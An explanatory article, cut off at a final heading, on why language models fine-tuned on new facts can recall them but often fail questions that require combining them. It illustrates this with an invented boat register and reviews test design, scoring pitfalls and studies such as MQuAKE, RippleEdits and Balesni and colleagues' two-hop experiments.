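# Why language models fine-tuned on stored facts fail questions that need inference from those facts

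## Recall, restatement and inference: the terms and an example

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of general text to predict how a text continues. To add facts missing from that text, such as a company's records or a port's bylaws, people can train the model further on documents that contain them, which is known as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning works well for getting a model to repeat facts but much less well for getting it to use them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on facts about invented people, for instance that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The models correctly answered questions about who Russ's spouse is or where Hay was born. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance if the instructions allowed only the bare answer, but did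 well if they could write out the steps first.

The models could state both facts, so missing data cannot explain this failure. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, call the mismatch the Knowing–Using Gap. Several groups have measured it in controlled experiments. Whether the gap appears, and how large it is, depends on the model, its training and how the model has to answer.

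### What a model is and what training changes

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, also known as transformer blocks. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta that Balesni and colleagues used, has 32 layers. Each layer revises the list for each token, drawing on the lists for the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state for the final token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

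A forward pass runs once through the model's layers, from lowest to highest. A lower layer can therefore use what a higher layer has computed only through a token the model has already generated.

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the layers that determine each revision. Leading models have more than a trillion parameters and learned from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Experiments on newly taught facts often use far smaller models, with about 400 million to 8 billion parameters.

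Training sets the parameters by next-token prediction. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T, the quantity to reduce is the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in the training text, and training adjusts each parameter slightly to lower it. If the text contains "Russ is married to Hay", the loss falls as "Hay" becomes more probable after "Russ is married to". The loss doesn't measure what else follows from the sentence. If the training text also includes questions that combine two facts, each given with only its answer, the loss on those answers still depends only on their probability. Balesni and colleagues point out that it is the same whether the model combined the facts or memorized the answer.

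Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters in this way. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains fewer parameters. It leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction, so the model computes with W′ = W + γBA, where A and B are thin matrices and γ is a fixed scale. The narrow dimension of A and B is the rank. For Llama 3.1 8B, Thinking Machines count about 3 million trainable parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256.

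Their experiments found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what the correction can hold. For supervised fine-tuning, they measured loss on instruction-following and reasoning data, so the results do not settle whether both methods leave a model equally able to draw conclusions from new facts. Two other studies give reason to doubt that they do. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. Dai and colleagues found that full fine-tuning memorized facts much faster than LoRA but gained no consistent advantage in using them.

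### Where the facts are, and how the model answers

In-weights knowledge is what a model has learned in training and can use without finding it in the prompt, the text the model receives when someone asks it something. In-context knowledge is information in the prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the main difference between learning from context and training is that reading a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

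A model can also answer either directly or after written reasoning, also known as chain of thought. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer, uses the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" A model answering directly writes "Camilo José Cela" with nothing before it. With written reasoning, the model first writes that Swift was born in 1989, then that Cela won the prize for 1989.

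The short and long replies set the network different tasks. In the long reply, once "1989" is in the text, it is in-context knowledge, and the network only has to answer an ordinary question about who won in 1989. To answer directly, the network has to get from Swift to Cela inside its hidden states. Evans uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for such conclusions, where the reasoning does not appear in the model's context.

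Even plain recall depends somewhat on how a model answers. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that prompting models to think step by step improved their recall of world knowledge. For example, listing Australia's large cities may help a model recall that Canberra is the capital. A claim that a model "has" a fact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the model had to answer.

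### Five sentences about a boat

An invented register of vessels is enough to show each kind of question. A lugger is a type of small sailing vessel.

> The Marrow is a lugger. Its owner is Ines Tarn. Ines Tarn lives in Port Sele. Luggers are class B vessels. Class B vessels must carry two lamps after dusk unless moored.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on these sentences until it can complete each one, then asks it the following questions with none of the sentences in the prompt.

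| Kind | Question | Answer | What it needs beyond lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Who is the owner of the Marrow? | Ines Tarn | Nothing |
| Restatement | To whom does the Marrow belong? | Ines Tarn | Matching new words to the same fact |
| Reversal | Which vessel does Ines Tarn own? | The Marrow | Reaching the fact from its other end |
| Chaining | In which town does the Marrow's owner live? | Port Sele | A second lookup that starts from the unnamed result of another |
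| Category membership | Is the Marrow a class B vessel? | Yes | Applying a statement about all luggers to one of them |
| Intersection | Which lugger belongs to Ines Tarn? | The Marrow | Finding the item that satisfies two facts at once |
| Rule with an exception | The Marrow is sailing after dusk. How many lamps must it carry? | Two | Finding the vessel's class, then checking every condition of the rule against the case |

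Questions that test recall or restatement count as recall questions because their answers appeared in the training text, either in the same words or in different ones. The rest are inference questions, whose answers never appeared in the training text but follow logically from it. A model's accuracy gap is its accuracy on recall questions minus its accuracy on inference questions about the same facts.

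Some models have trouble even with restatement. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and their capitals. One copy first practised on facts in five forms, including questions and commands, while the other saw the same facts only as statements. Both then received identical training on new facts, all written as "The capital of X is Y." Afterwards, both could complete that sentence with the right capital almost every time. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy with varied practice gave the right capital for 97.7% of the facts and the other for none. The second copy still got none right after four times as much training on the new facts, but it got most of them right when the list entry ended with "is" instead of a colon.

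A model may therefore answer an inference question wrongly because of how the question is worded. Models with extensive practice in answering questions should be less affected, but researchers can't assume this when they test a model.

A reversal uses one fact and asks for the item that was previously given. The relation word often has to change too. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, trained a model on nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested whether it preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the contradictory version. They also noticed that other facts can help a model answer a reversed question. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may complete "eagles are a type of" correctly because it has also learned that eagles have wings. In a strict reversal,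 no other trained fact gives such help. The question about Ines Tarn's vessel is a strict reversal because the register's only other fact about her is her town. It would not be one if the training text also said that she sails a lugger.

Chaining means following two or more facts in sequence. Each lookup is a hop, and the item that links them without appearing in the question is the bridge entity, here Ines Tarn. Written as functions, the question is town(owner(Marrow)), and the outer function can't be evaluated until the inner one has a value. Dai and colleagues built such questions from a biomedical database. Their models learned that IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and were then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo.

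Category membership resembles chaining, since the Marrow leads to "lugger" and "lugger" to "class B". But "Luggers are class B vessels" is a general statement, which holds for every lugger and does not imply the reverse. A model that has only learned to associate the three terms will correctly classify the Marrow as class B, but it may also classify every class B vessel as a lugger, which does not follow. Lampinen and colleagues raise the same worry about syllogisms, arguments such as "all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, therefore all troff are yomp". Association happens to give the right conclusion in this example, but it gives the wrong one in most other syllogistic forms, for instance when "some" replaces "all".

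The difficulty of an intersection question depends on which item the two facts share. Dai and colleagues asked which gene or protein is a carrier for both of the drugs acitretin and propiolactone. The answer, ALB, was also the answer to the training question about each drug, so a model could succeed by repeating what it had memorized for either one. Their models did far better on these questions than on chaining. In the Marrow's case, the shared item is the subject of both facts, so the model has to reverse each fact before it can compare them.

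Applying the rule about lamps takes the most inference. Under this rule, a class B vessel must carry two lamps after dusk unless it is moored. The register does not state that the Marrow is class B, so the model has to derive that from its being a lugger. The prompt supplies the hour and the fact that the boat is sailing, while the rule and the vessel's type are stored in the weights, so the question combines in-context and in-weights knowledge.

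### What must follow and what is only likely

An answer follows deductively from stored facts if the truth of those facts guarantees that the answer is true, by the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*. An inductive argument doesn't provide this guarantee. Even if all swans observed so far have been white and Smoothy is a swan, Smoothy may be black.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, make a corresponding division for language models. A paraphrase states the same fact in different words. They use "entailment" for conclusions that are certain given the facts. For example, if John lives in Tokyo, Tokyo is in Japan and people in Japan speak Japanese, then people speak Japanese where John lives. In statistical generalization, the model infers something probable. If Mary grew up in France, went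 to French schools and writes her books in French, she is very likely a native speaker of French, even though no text has said so.

The question of where the Marrow is usually kept has only a probable answer. Port Sele is a sensible guess, because people tend to keep boats near home, but it does not follow from the five sentences. A model that has only associated "Marrow" with "Port Sele" would give that answer both here and to the chaining question, where it happens to be correct. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that a single mechanism, the association of concepts, produces both the sound deductions that models make from newly learned facts and the false statements they invent. If they are right, one correct answer is weak evidence that a model has made an inference.

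The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and reversal falls between paraphrase and entailment. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) catalogues 25 ways to reword English, including the change from "Google bought YouTube" to "YouTube was sold to Google". Annotators accepted about three quarters of such changes as paraphrases. By that standard, "Ines Tarn owns the Marrow" is a paraphrase of the second sentence of the register. But a network that learned to produce "Ines Tarn" after "Marrow" may not have learned to produce "Marrow" after "Ines Tarn". Lampinen and colleagues make a usable distinction. They count a question as a rephrasing if it keeps the direction of the trained fact and as a reversal if it turns the fact round, even if a linguist would call both paraphrases.

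Some conclusions depend on the meaning of a word. In the encyclopedia's example, Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, and therefore Greg's cousin. Many logicians would not count this as deductively valid, because it depends on what "cousin" means and not on the form of the sentences. The question "Does the Marrow have sails?" also depends on a word's meaning. Anyone who knows what a lugger is can answer it with certainty, but the model has to supply that definition from its earlier training.

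When a rule has an exception and a question leaves open whether it applies, the answer falls between entailment and likelihood. Most people would accept "two" as the answer to "How many lamps must the Marrow carry after dusk?", but it stops being right once someone adds that the boat is moored. Logicians call such conclusions defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* contrasts them with the conclusions of classical logic, which never have to be withdrawn when new information arrives. A question about the lamps tests entailment only if it makes clear whether the boat is moored.

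Loose rewording can add a guess to the original fact. Bhagat and Hovy's catalogue also includes the step from "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" to "Google bought YouTube", which is a prediction. Similarly, rewording "Ines Tarn lives in Port Sele" as "Ines Tarn's home port is Port Sele" suggests that the boat is based there. In augmentation, which adds generated text such as paraphrases to the training data, a careless paraphrase can teach the model something that the original facts do not support.

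### What a query engine supplies

The questions about the owner and her town are routine for an ordinary database, but such questions were not always routine. *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970), the paper that introduced relational databases, described systems that held data in fixed trees, so a program had to follow the path laid down in the file. Codd arranged one set of facts about parts and projects in five ways and showed that a program written for any one arrangement would fail on at least three of the others, even though all five contained the same information.

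In Codd's alternative, data are relations, that is, tables of rows, and a user may take any columns as known and ask for the rest. He named this symmetric exploitation. With a table `owner(vessel, person)`, finding the owner of the Marrow and finding the vessel of Ines Tarn are the same operation with a different column filled in. For chaining, the language has the join. Codd defines the natural join of relations R and S as

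R∗S = {(a, b, c) : R(a, b) and S(b, c)}

With R for ownership and S for residence, the join contains the row (Marrow, Ines Tarn, Port Sele), and dropping the middle column leaves the answer. In SQL, the standard query language, the whole question is:

```sql
SELECT lives.town
FROM owner JOIN lives ON owner.person = lives.person
WHERE owner.vessel = 'Marrow';
```

The query works for any vessel in the table, including one entered a second ago. The join leaves out any row that has no match. In PostgreSQL's manual page *Joins Between Tables*, a query that pairs weather records with city locations returns nothing for Hayward, because the cities table has no entry for it. A language model assigns some probability to every possible next token, whatever it has learned, so it may well produce a town even when there is no match.

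Somebody still has to write the rule about lamps, with its exception, into a query for the engine. Codd called the systems he was discussing "noninferential". A join may also produce a result that doesn't mean what the user hopes. Codd warned of a "connection trap", in which a user wrongly concludes that a supplier serves a project because the supplier provides a part that the project uses. Similarly, the path from the Marrow through its owner to Port Sele gives the town where the owner lives, and a user who reads it as the boat's berth makes the same mistake as an associating model.

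The engine does provide a set of operations that are separate from the data and apply to every row. In a fine-tuned model, the same parameters store the facts and do any combining of them. Next-token training on the five sentences rewards only the completion of those sentences, so any ability to reverse or join them must come from earlier training and also work on facts learned later. The experiment by Jang and colleagues shows that such a transfer can happen, at least for retrieval. After practice with varied requests about some countries, the model learned facts about other countries and could retrieve them through requests it had never seen.

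## How tests separate recall from inference

Showing that a model can recall the boat register but can't draw inferences from it requires evidence of both from the same model, answering in the same way. The model has to name Ines Tarn as the Marrow's owner and Port Sele as her town, but fail to name the town where the Marrow's owner lives. Without the recall questions, a wrong answer about the owner's town could mean that the model never learned one of the facts. A right answer isn't conclusive either, because it may come from somewhere other than the register.

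### Building the test

The facts must be new to the model, or researchers can't tell what the training added. Inventing people and places is the surest way to ensure this. Researchers who use real facts have to test the model on them before training. Dai and colleagues used a biomedical and an academic database, and asked six models 1,000 recall questions from each before training. The models got between 3.8% and 6.0% right. In the experiments that taught only the facts behind a single question, the researchers also discarded any case in which the model could already answer one of the recall questions.

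Recall has to be scored on the same facts that the inference questions need, because a model that recalls 95% of the stored facts may still miss the ones that the test combines. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) uses questions of the form "What is the birthday of X's friend?" and counts a question only if the model can both name the friend and give that friend's birthday when asked separately. The models still rarely gave the birthday when the counted questions were about people in a held-out group.

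The inference questions must also be absent from the training data, which can be done in two ways. Dai and colleagues left out every question that combined two facts. Balesni and colleagues trained their models on such questions about some characters and tested them on questions about others. Failure in the second design is stronger evidence of a problem with inference, because the model has practiced that form of question. The first design is closer to what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on its records and then lets staff ask it whatever they need to know.

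A score also has to beat chance, and the chance level is not always obvious. For "Is the Marrow a class B vessel?" it is 50%. For a question about towns, it depends on how many owners live in each town. If 30% of the owners live in Port Sele, a model that always answers "Port Sele" scores 30% even if it has learned nothing about any boat.

Accuracy can also miss partial knowledge that the loss detects. Suppose the register has 20 equally common towns and the model has learned only that the answer is one of them. It gives each a probability of 1/20, so its loss on the correct answer is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the model raises the correct town's probability to 1/5 but gives another town 1/4, it still answers wrongly, but the loss falls to ln 5, or about 1.6. To test whether a loss is better than chance, researchers can shuffle the answers among the questions and compute it again, as Balesni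 and colleagues did. The shuffled answers have the same form and frequencies as the real ones. If the loss is the same for both, the model has learned what an answer looks like but not which answer belongs to which question.

### What the scores should be

Suppose a model recalls 95% of the owners and 95% of the owners' towns. A two-hop question needs both facts. If the two lookups succeed or fail independently, a model that combines facts perfectly should score

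0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%.

The assumption of independence matters little here. The model fails to recall 5% of the facts of each type, so even if no boat is missing both facts, it recalls both for 90% of the boats. Imperfect recall therefore can't explain a two-hop score of 5%, though it explains more in longer chains. With four independent lookups, a model that combines facts perfectly has an expected score of 0.95⁴, or about 81%, which is 14 points below its recall score.

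In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure that allows for imperfect recall, the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts:

compositionality gap = 1 − (questions with both hops and the two-hop answer right) / (questions with both hops right)

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses 20 two-fact chains, including one from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, recalled both facts in every chain but answered only 12 of the combined questions in one phrasing and 14 in another, a gap of 40% or 30%. With so few chains, two answers change the gap by ten points. The three models in the study typically erred by giving the bridge entity, which links the two facts, for instance "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This error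 suggests that the first lookup worked and the second didn't happen. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), a study of two-hop questions in several languages, models failed in this way at rates of up to 18%. The gap depends on the model and the set of questions, so no single figure applies to language models in general.

For fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues take the accuracy gap at the end of training, T_max:

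ΔA = A_recall(T_max) − A_inference(T_max)

They add the time lag between memorizing a fact and being able to use it:

ΔT = T_inference − T_recall

T_recall is the first epoch, or pass through the training data, at which the model recalls all the facts it has been taught. T_inference is the first epoch from which it answers the inference question correctly for a set number of epochs in a row, here ten, so one lucky answer doesn't count.

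Their results for chaining with Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with LoRA, show why both the lag and the accuracy gap are necessary. Recall was complete after 10.9 epochs on average and inference after 16.9, a lag of 6.0 epochs. After 30 epochs, however, the model recalled all the facts and answered only 33% of the inference questions, an accuracy gap of 67 points. The lag does not reflect this failure because the average for T_inference covers only the runs in which the model learned to use its facts, and in most runs it never did.

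A test's result can also depend on how long the model was trained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer from scratch on symbolic facts and some of their combinations. It soon memorized the combinations it was shown. Much later it began to answer new combinations of the same facts, and eventually it got them all right. But when the second fact in a question had never appeared in a trained combination, accuracy stayed near chance throughout training. A test early in training would have shown the model failing both kinds of question.

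None of these measures is visible in a single overall score. Take a test with 90 recall questions and 10 inference questions, on which a model scores 95% and 5%:

(90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05) / 100 = (85.5 + 0.5) / 100 = 86%

The model that scored 86% would have scored 50% if half the questions had required inference. A buyer who sees the 86% would reasonably conclude that the model has mastered the register.

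Pooling results across question types can also hide success. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models on 7,232 two-hop questions about real facts. When GPT-4o knew both facts and had to answer directly, it got 7.6% of the two-hop questions right. It got 84.5% right when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. The overall figure is low because 6,975 of the questions have a year as the bridge entity.

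### Right answers without inference, wrong answers despite the ability

When a test uses real facts, a model can answer correctly without making the inference. Yang and colleagues give the example of an unfinished sentence about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The correct ending is the United States, which held the 1984 games in Los Angeles. But Johansson is American, so her name and her country appear together in a great deal of text, and a model could answer correctly without ever retrieving 1984. The sentence also breaks off after "the country of", and those words alone may be enough to produce the answer because "United States" so often follows them.

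To rule out the first shortcut, the researchers searched 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of them. To rule out the second, they asked each question again without the name ("In the year the person was born …") and dropped it for any model that still answered correctly. They also dropped replies in which the model listed several candidates or named the year before naming the country, since neither is a direct answer. Models scored about three times as high on a similar mix of questions without these precautions.

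In 85% of the questions that Press and colleagues used, the subject and the answer occurred together in one public collection of training text. A model may have seen two names together and still have worked out the connection, so we can't conclude that 85% of the correct answers came from recall. Filtering out these questions removes cases in which nobody can tell recall from inference, and some of those were probably real inferences.

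The training data of most models are secret, so researchers can only approximate them by searching other documents. OLMo 7B is an exception because its developers published all its training data in order. Yang and colleagues found 110 two-fact questions for which OLMo recalled both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, although the subject and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. These answers are few, but they show that a model of this size can sometimes combine facts without a shortcut.

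Tests that supply the facts in the prompt have a similar weakness. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined HotpotQA, a reading test whose questions are meant to require two steps of reasoning across linked paragraphs. Of 100 questions, only 27 needed both steps. Another 35 could be answered in one step because the wrong paragraphs were weak distractors. In most of these, a reader could find the answer by looking for the right type, such as a person or a city.

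Another way to detect shortcuts is to look for the bridge entity inside the network. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used 45,595 pairs of one-hop and two-hop prompts to test whether mentioning "the singer of 'Superstition'" made Stevie Wonder more prominent in the hidden states, and whether making him more prominent brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him. Both happened in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. For some types of fact the figure was above 80%. The test doesn't require the model to answer correctly, but it would miss any inference that takes another route through the network.

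Invented facts remove most of these shortcuts, but they can also make a model seem worse at inference than it is. Balesni and colleagues warn that their training differed from how leading models learn. Each of their bridge entities appeared in exactly two facts and at most one combined question, whereas a real person or country appears in many connections. The models may therefore have had little reason to learn a general way of combining facts instead of memorizing each answer. They also found that a model could sometimes combine an invented fact with one it knew from its original training, so failure on two invented facts doesn't show that models can never combine facts without writing out the steps.

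### Tests from knowledge editing

Some of the first systematic tests of this kind came from research on knowledge editing, which tries to change a single fact in a trained model without fully retraining it. Researchers used to check whether the model gave the new answer, including when the question was reworded, and whether unrelated facts had stayed the same. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added questions about the consequences of an edit. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change as well.

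Many of the edits are deliberately false, so the new answer can't come from earlier training. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model already stores the fact that Watt worked for the university. It should therefore answer "Beijing" when asked for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters.

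The researchers used only chains in which GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, knew every original fact. Their results for this model keep recall and inference apart:

| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% |
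| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% |

ROME changes the weights of one layer so that a subject leads to a new answer, and MEMIT extends the method to many facts and several layers. Both methods installed most of the facts, but the edited models failed to use them to answer multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts. Fine-tuning left the model with all the necessary facts in only about a quarter of the chains, so much of its failure on these questions is a failure of recall. The unedited model knew every fact and still missed about 60% of the questions, so editing made an existing weakness much worse.

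He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, repeated the test on two-hop questions and reported accuracy on each hop separately, so the multiplication rule can be applied. After an edit to the first fact at layer 5 of GPT-J, the model correctly answered 92.5% of the questions about that fact and 90.8% of those about the second. If it had combined the facts perfectly, it would have answered about 84% of the two-hop questions, but it answered 28.3%. When the edit changed the second fact instead, the expected score was about 60% and the actual score was 3.9%. Recall was lower in this case, but not by nearly enough to explain the low score.

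The *MQuAKE* benchmark had a fault that could cause correct inferences to be marked wrong. Some researchers loaded the edits for all the questions in its 3,000-question set at once. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that, in 998 cases, the edits for one question then contradicted the expected answer to another. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024, so earlier scores with all the edits loaded are not comparable with later ones.

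In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences with a benchmark named RippleEdits. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also list Prince as that person's sibling. It should be able to give the new sibling's profession, and to name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. The edit should also hold when a question uses his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. The model's answers about his other siblings and his mother should not change.

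Models nearly always passed the test that used another name for the subject, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. GPT-2 edited with ROME averaged 26.5% on logical consequences, such as the reversed sibling relation, and about 38% on each type of two-hop question. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the wrong answers. The model gave the pre-edit answer in 27% of them, declined to answer in 31%, and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in 42%. An accuracy score counts all three as errors, although only the first group shows a model that simply didn't carry the change through.

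RippleEdits counts a question only if the edit worked and the model could recall the relevant facts beforehand. This is the right control for a claim about one model, but it complicates comparisons because each model is scored on a different set of questions. For edits about recent events, 29% of the test questions counted for GPT-2 and 55% for GPT-3. When Yang and colleagues compared models on their questions about real facts, they used only those for which every model could recall both facts.

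### How the scoring changes the verdict

Suppose a model is asked where the Marrow's owner lives, and it gives "London" a probability of 10%, "Port Sele" 4% and three other towns on the register 1% each. In a multiple-choice test where the options are Port Sele and those three towns, "Port Sele" has the highest likelihood, so the model passes. If it has to write its own answer, it writes "London" and fails. The multiple-choice result shows that something the model learned about Port Sele affects its answer probabilities, but a user would never see that effect in the written answer.

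Results from He and colleagues suggest how much the scoring method can affect the success rate. After ROME edits at layer 20, GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one on 73% of reworded prompts from CounterFact, another set of editing tests. When it wrote answers to reworded questions from *MQuAKE*, it gave the new answer about 30% of the time. The two tests use different facts, so the scoring may account for only part of the difference.

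Tests with written answers need a rule for what counts as correct. If the correct answer is "Port Sele", the reply "Port Sele, on the coast" is wrong under exact match. It is correct under a rule that accepts any reply containing the right name, but so is "Port Sele or London". Cohen and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens and accepted any reply that contained one of the answer's known names. Dai and colleagues used exact match when they taught 1,000 facts together. When they taught the facts for one question at a time, they accepted a reply that contained the answer or was contained in it, so "Port" would pass for "Port Sele". Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 33% on chaining under the looser rule and 8% under the stricter one. The number of facts changed too, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

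Allowing a model several attempts raises its score further. Zhong and colleagues ask each multi-hop question in three phrasings and count it as correct if the model gets any of them right. A model with an independent 10% chance on each phrasing would pass about 27% of the questions (1 − 0.9³), compared with 0.1% if it had to get all three right. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller, but the edited models' scores of about 7% are low even under this generous rule.

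When a model writes out its reasoning, a test can score the steps as well as the final answer. *PokeMQA* (2023) counts a multi-hop answer only if every intermediate answer is also right, so a model that reaches the correct town through the wrong owner gets no credit. This isn't possible when the model answers directly, because it shows no steps. Written reasoning can also be marked wrong because of its formatting. Dai and colleagues scored only the text after the label "Answer:" and marked a reply wrong if the label was missing.

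### A system trained on a curated database

Applied projects seldom use these controls. In *PlantGPT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 101,000 question-answer pairs about Arabidopsis, a small plant that geneticists use as a model species. The pairs came from curated databases that link genes to visible traits and functions. The finished system also searches the abstracts of about 60,000 articles and adds relevant passages to the prompt.

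Nine specialists graded answers to 110 questions on a 100-point scale, with 20 points for scientific accuracy and the rest for qualities such as relevance, clarity and references. The fine-tuned model averaged 59.4 alone and 69.3 with retrieved passages, while Claude 3 Opus scored 68.5 without fine-tuning or retrieval. These scores don't separate recall from inference, though they may help a biologist choose a tool. A clear, well-referenced answer earns points whether the model recalled it or inferred it, and the main results don't distinguish questions whose answers were in the training pairs from questions that required combining those pairs. Retrieval also mixes knowledge from the supplied passages with knowledge stored in the model's weights.

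The researchers wrote ten further questions they call inferential and scored them separately, with 25 points for logical reasoning. The results they describe are for Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview, so they don't show what the fine-tuned model can infer. Some of the training pairs were also "inferential". For each gene, another language model wrote a question and answer about processes the gene might be involved in. The answer to a test question of that type could therefore be in the training data, in which case the question would test recall.

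Scores on the 110 questions hint at a gap between recall and inference. Across all the systems tested, questions like "What is its function?" tended to score high, and those beginning with "How" or "Why" tended to score low. But the low-scoring questions also dealt with newer and more disputed research and often had several parts, so the need for inference is only one possible reason. In another test, PlantGPT answered 30 questions about rice, wheat and maize, and o1-preview gave it an average of 6.1 out of 10 for transferring knowledge from Arabidopsis. Llama 3 was presumably trained on text about all three crops before its fine-tuning, so good answers need not be inferences from the new data.

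The experiments by Dai and colleagues show that a domain study can report recall and inference separately. After learning 1,000 biomedical facts, Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of them and correctly answered 12.4% of the questions that required chaining facts. The records behind PlantGPT would support the same kind of test. Some link a trait to a gene and others link a gene to its function, so a question could name the trait and ask for the function without mentioning the gene. The question would count only if the fine-tuned model could already recall each of the two records separately with retrieval switched off.

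## Combining two facts learned separately

Suppose one training document says Ines Tarn owns a boat called the Marrow, another says she lives in Port Sele, and no document mentions the boat and the town together. The model must then combine two facts it learned separately to answer directly where the boat's owner lives.

Researchers have asked language models questions of this kind since at least 2019, when the oLMpics tests included some about real people and things. When the facts are real, models may answer using the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues had to filter out in 2024. With invented facts, researchers can decide which ones appear together in training.

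### Invented facts in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 sets of three items joined by two facts, such as Russ, his spouse Hay and her birthplace, Showing. They worded every fact in 30 ways and kept the two facts of a set in separate training documents. For 450 of the sets, the training data also contained two-hop questions, which require both facts, with some answered directly and others step by step. The researchers tested on the other 243 sets, which had no two-hop questions in the training data.

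The four models were Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and each went through the training data once. The test prompts contained 20 worked examples and an instruction either to answer step by step or to give only the answer. For the open models, Llama and Qwen, the researchers also allowed only tokens that belonged to one of the possible answers. A reply that named the bridge entity did not count as a direct answer.

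The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, and their accuracy was high when they wrote out their reasoning. When they answered directly, their accuracy stayed at chance, even though they had practised the question format on 450 other sets. Their loss on the correct direct answers was also no lower than on shuffled ones.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the training mix for Llama 3 8B. Without examples of written reasoning, the model recalled single facts as well as before but did much worse at written reasoning about the test sets. Its direct answers were at chance with every mix. The good results with written reasoning therefore depended partly on practice with similar questions, which a company fine-tuning a model on plain records would not provide.

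### Two attempts to make the first lookup work

A forward pass runs through a model's layers from lowest to highest, so the layer in which each fact is stored could matter. Suppose a question asks for the town of a boat's owner. If the model stores the owner's town in a lower layer than the boat's owner, the forward pass reaches the town's layer before the owner has been identified. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the models to store the facts for the first lookup in lower layers than those for the second, but direct answers did not improve.

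They also tried to make the model work out the bridge entity on the way to its answer. To the ordinary loss they added a second term with a small weight c, which they set to 0.01 or 0.1:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the usual next-token loss. L_aux is low when a hidden state inside the network already represents the bridge entity. The researchers measured this in two ways. They decoded the hidden state as if it were the model's final output and checked whether it predicted the bridge entity's token. They also checked whether the hidden state pointed in the same direction as the model's input vector for that token.

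L_aux fell to zero on the training questions. On the test questions, it was unstable with the decoding method and soon showed signs of overfitting with the direction method. Two-hop accuracy did not rise with either method. The models had evidently learned which bridge entity went with each training question, but not how to find one for a new question. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model that found the bridge entity would use it. Balesni and colleagues make a related criticism of their own method, which rewards the model for representing the bridge entity but not for starting another lookup from it.

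### Facts that appear together

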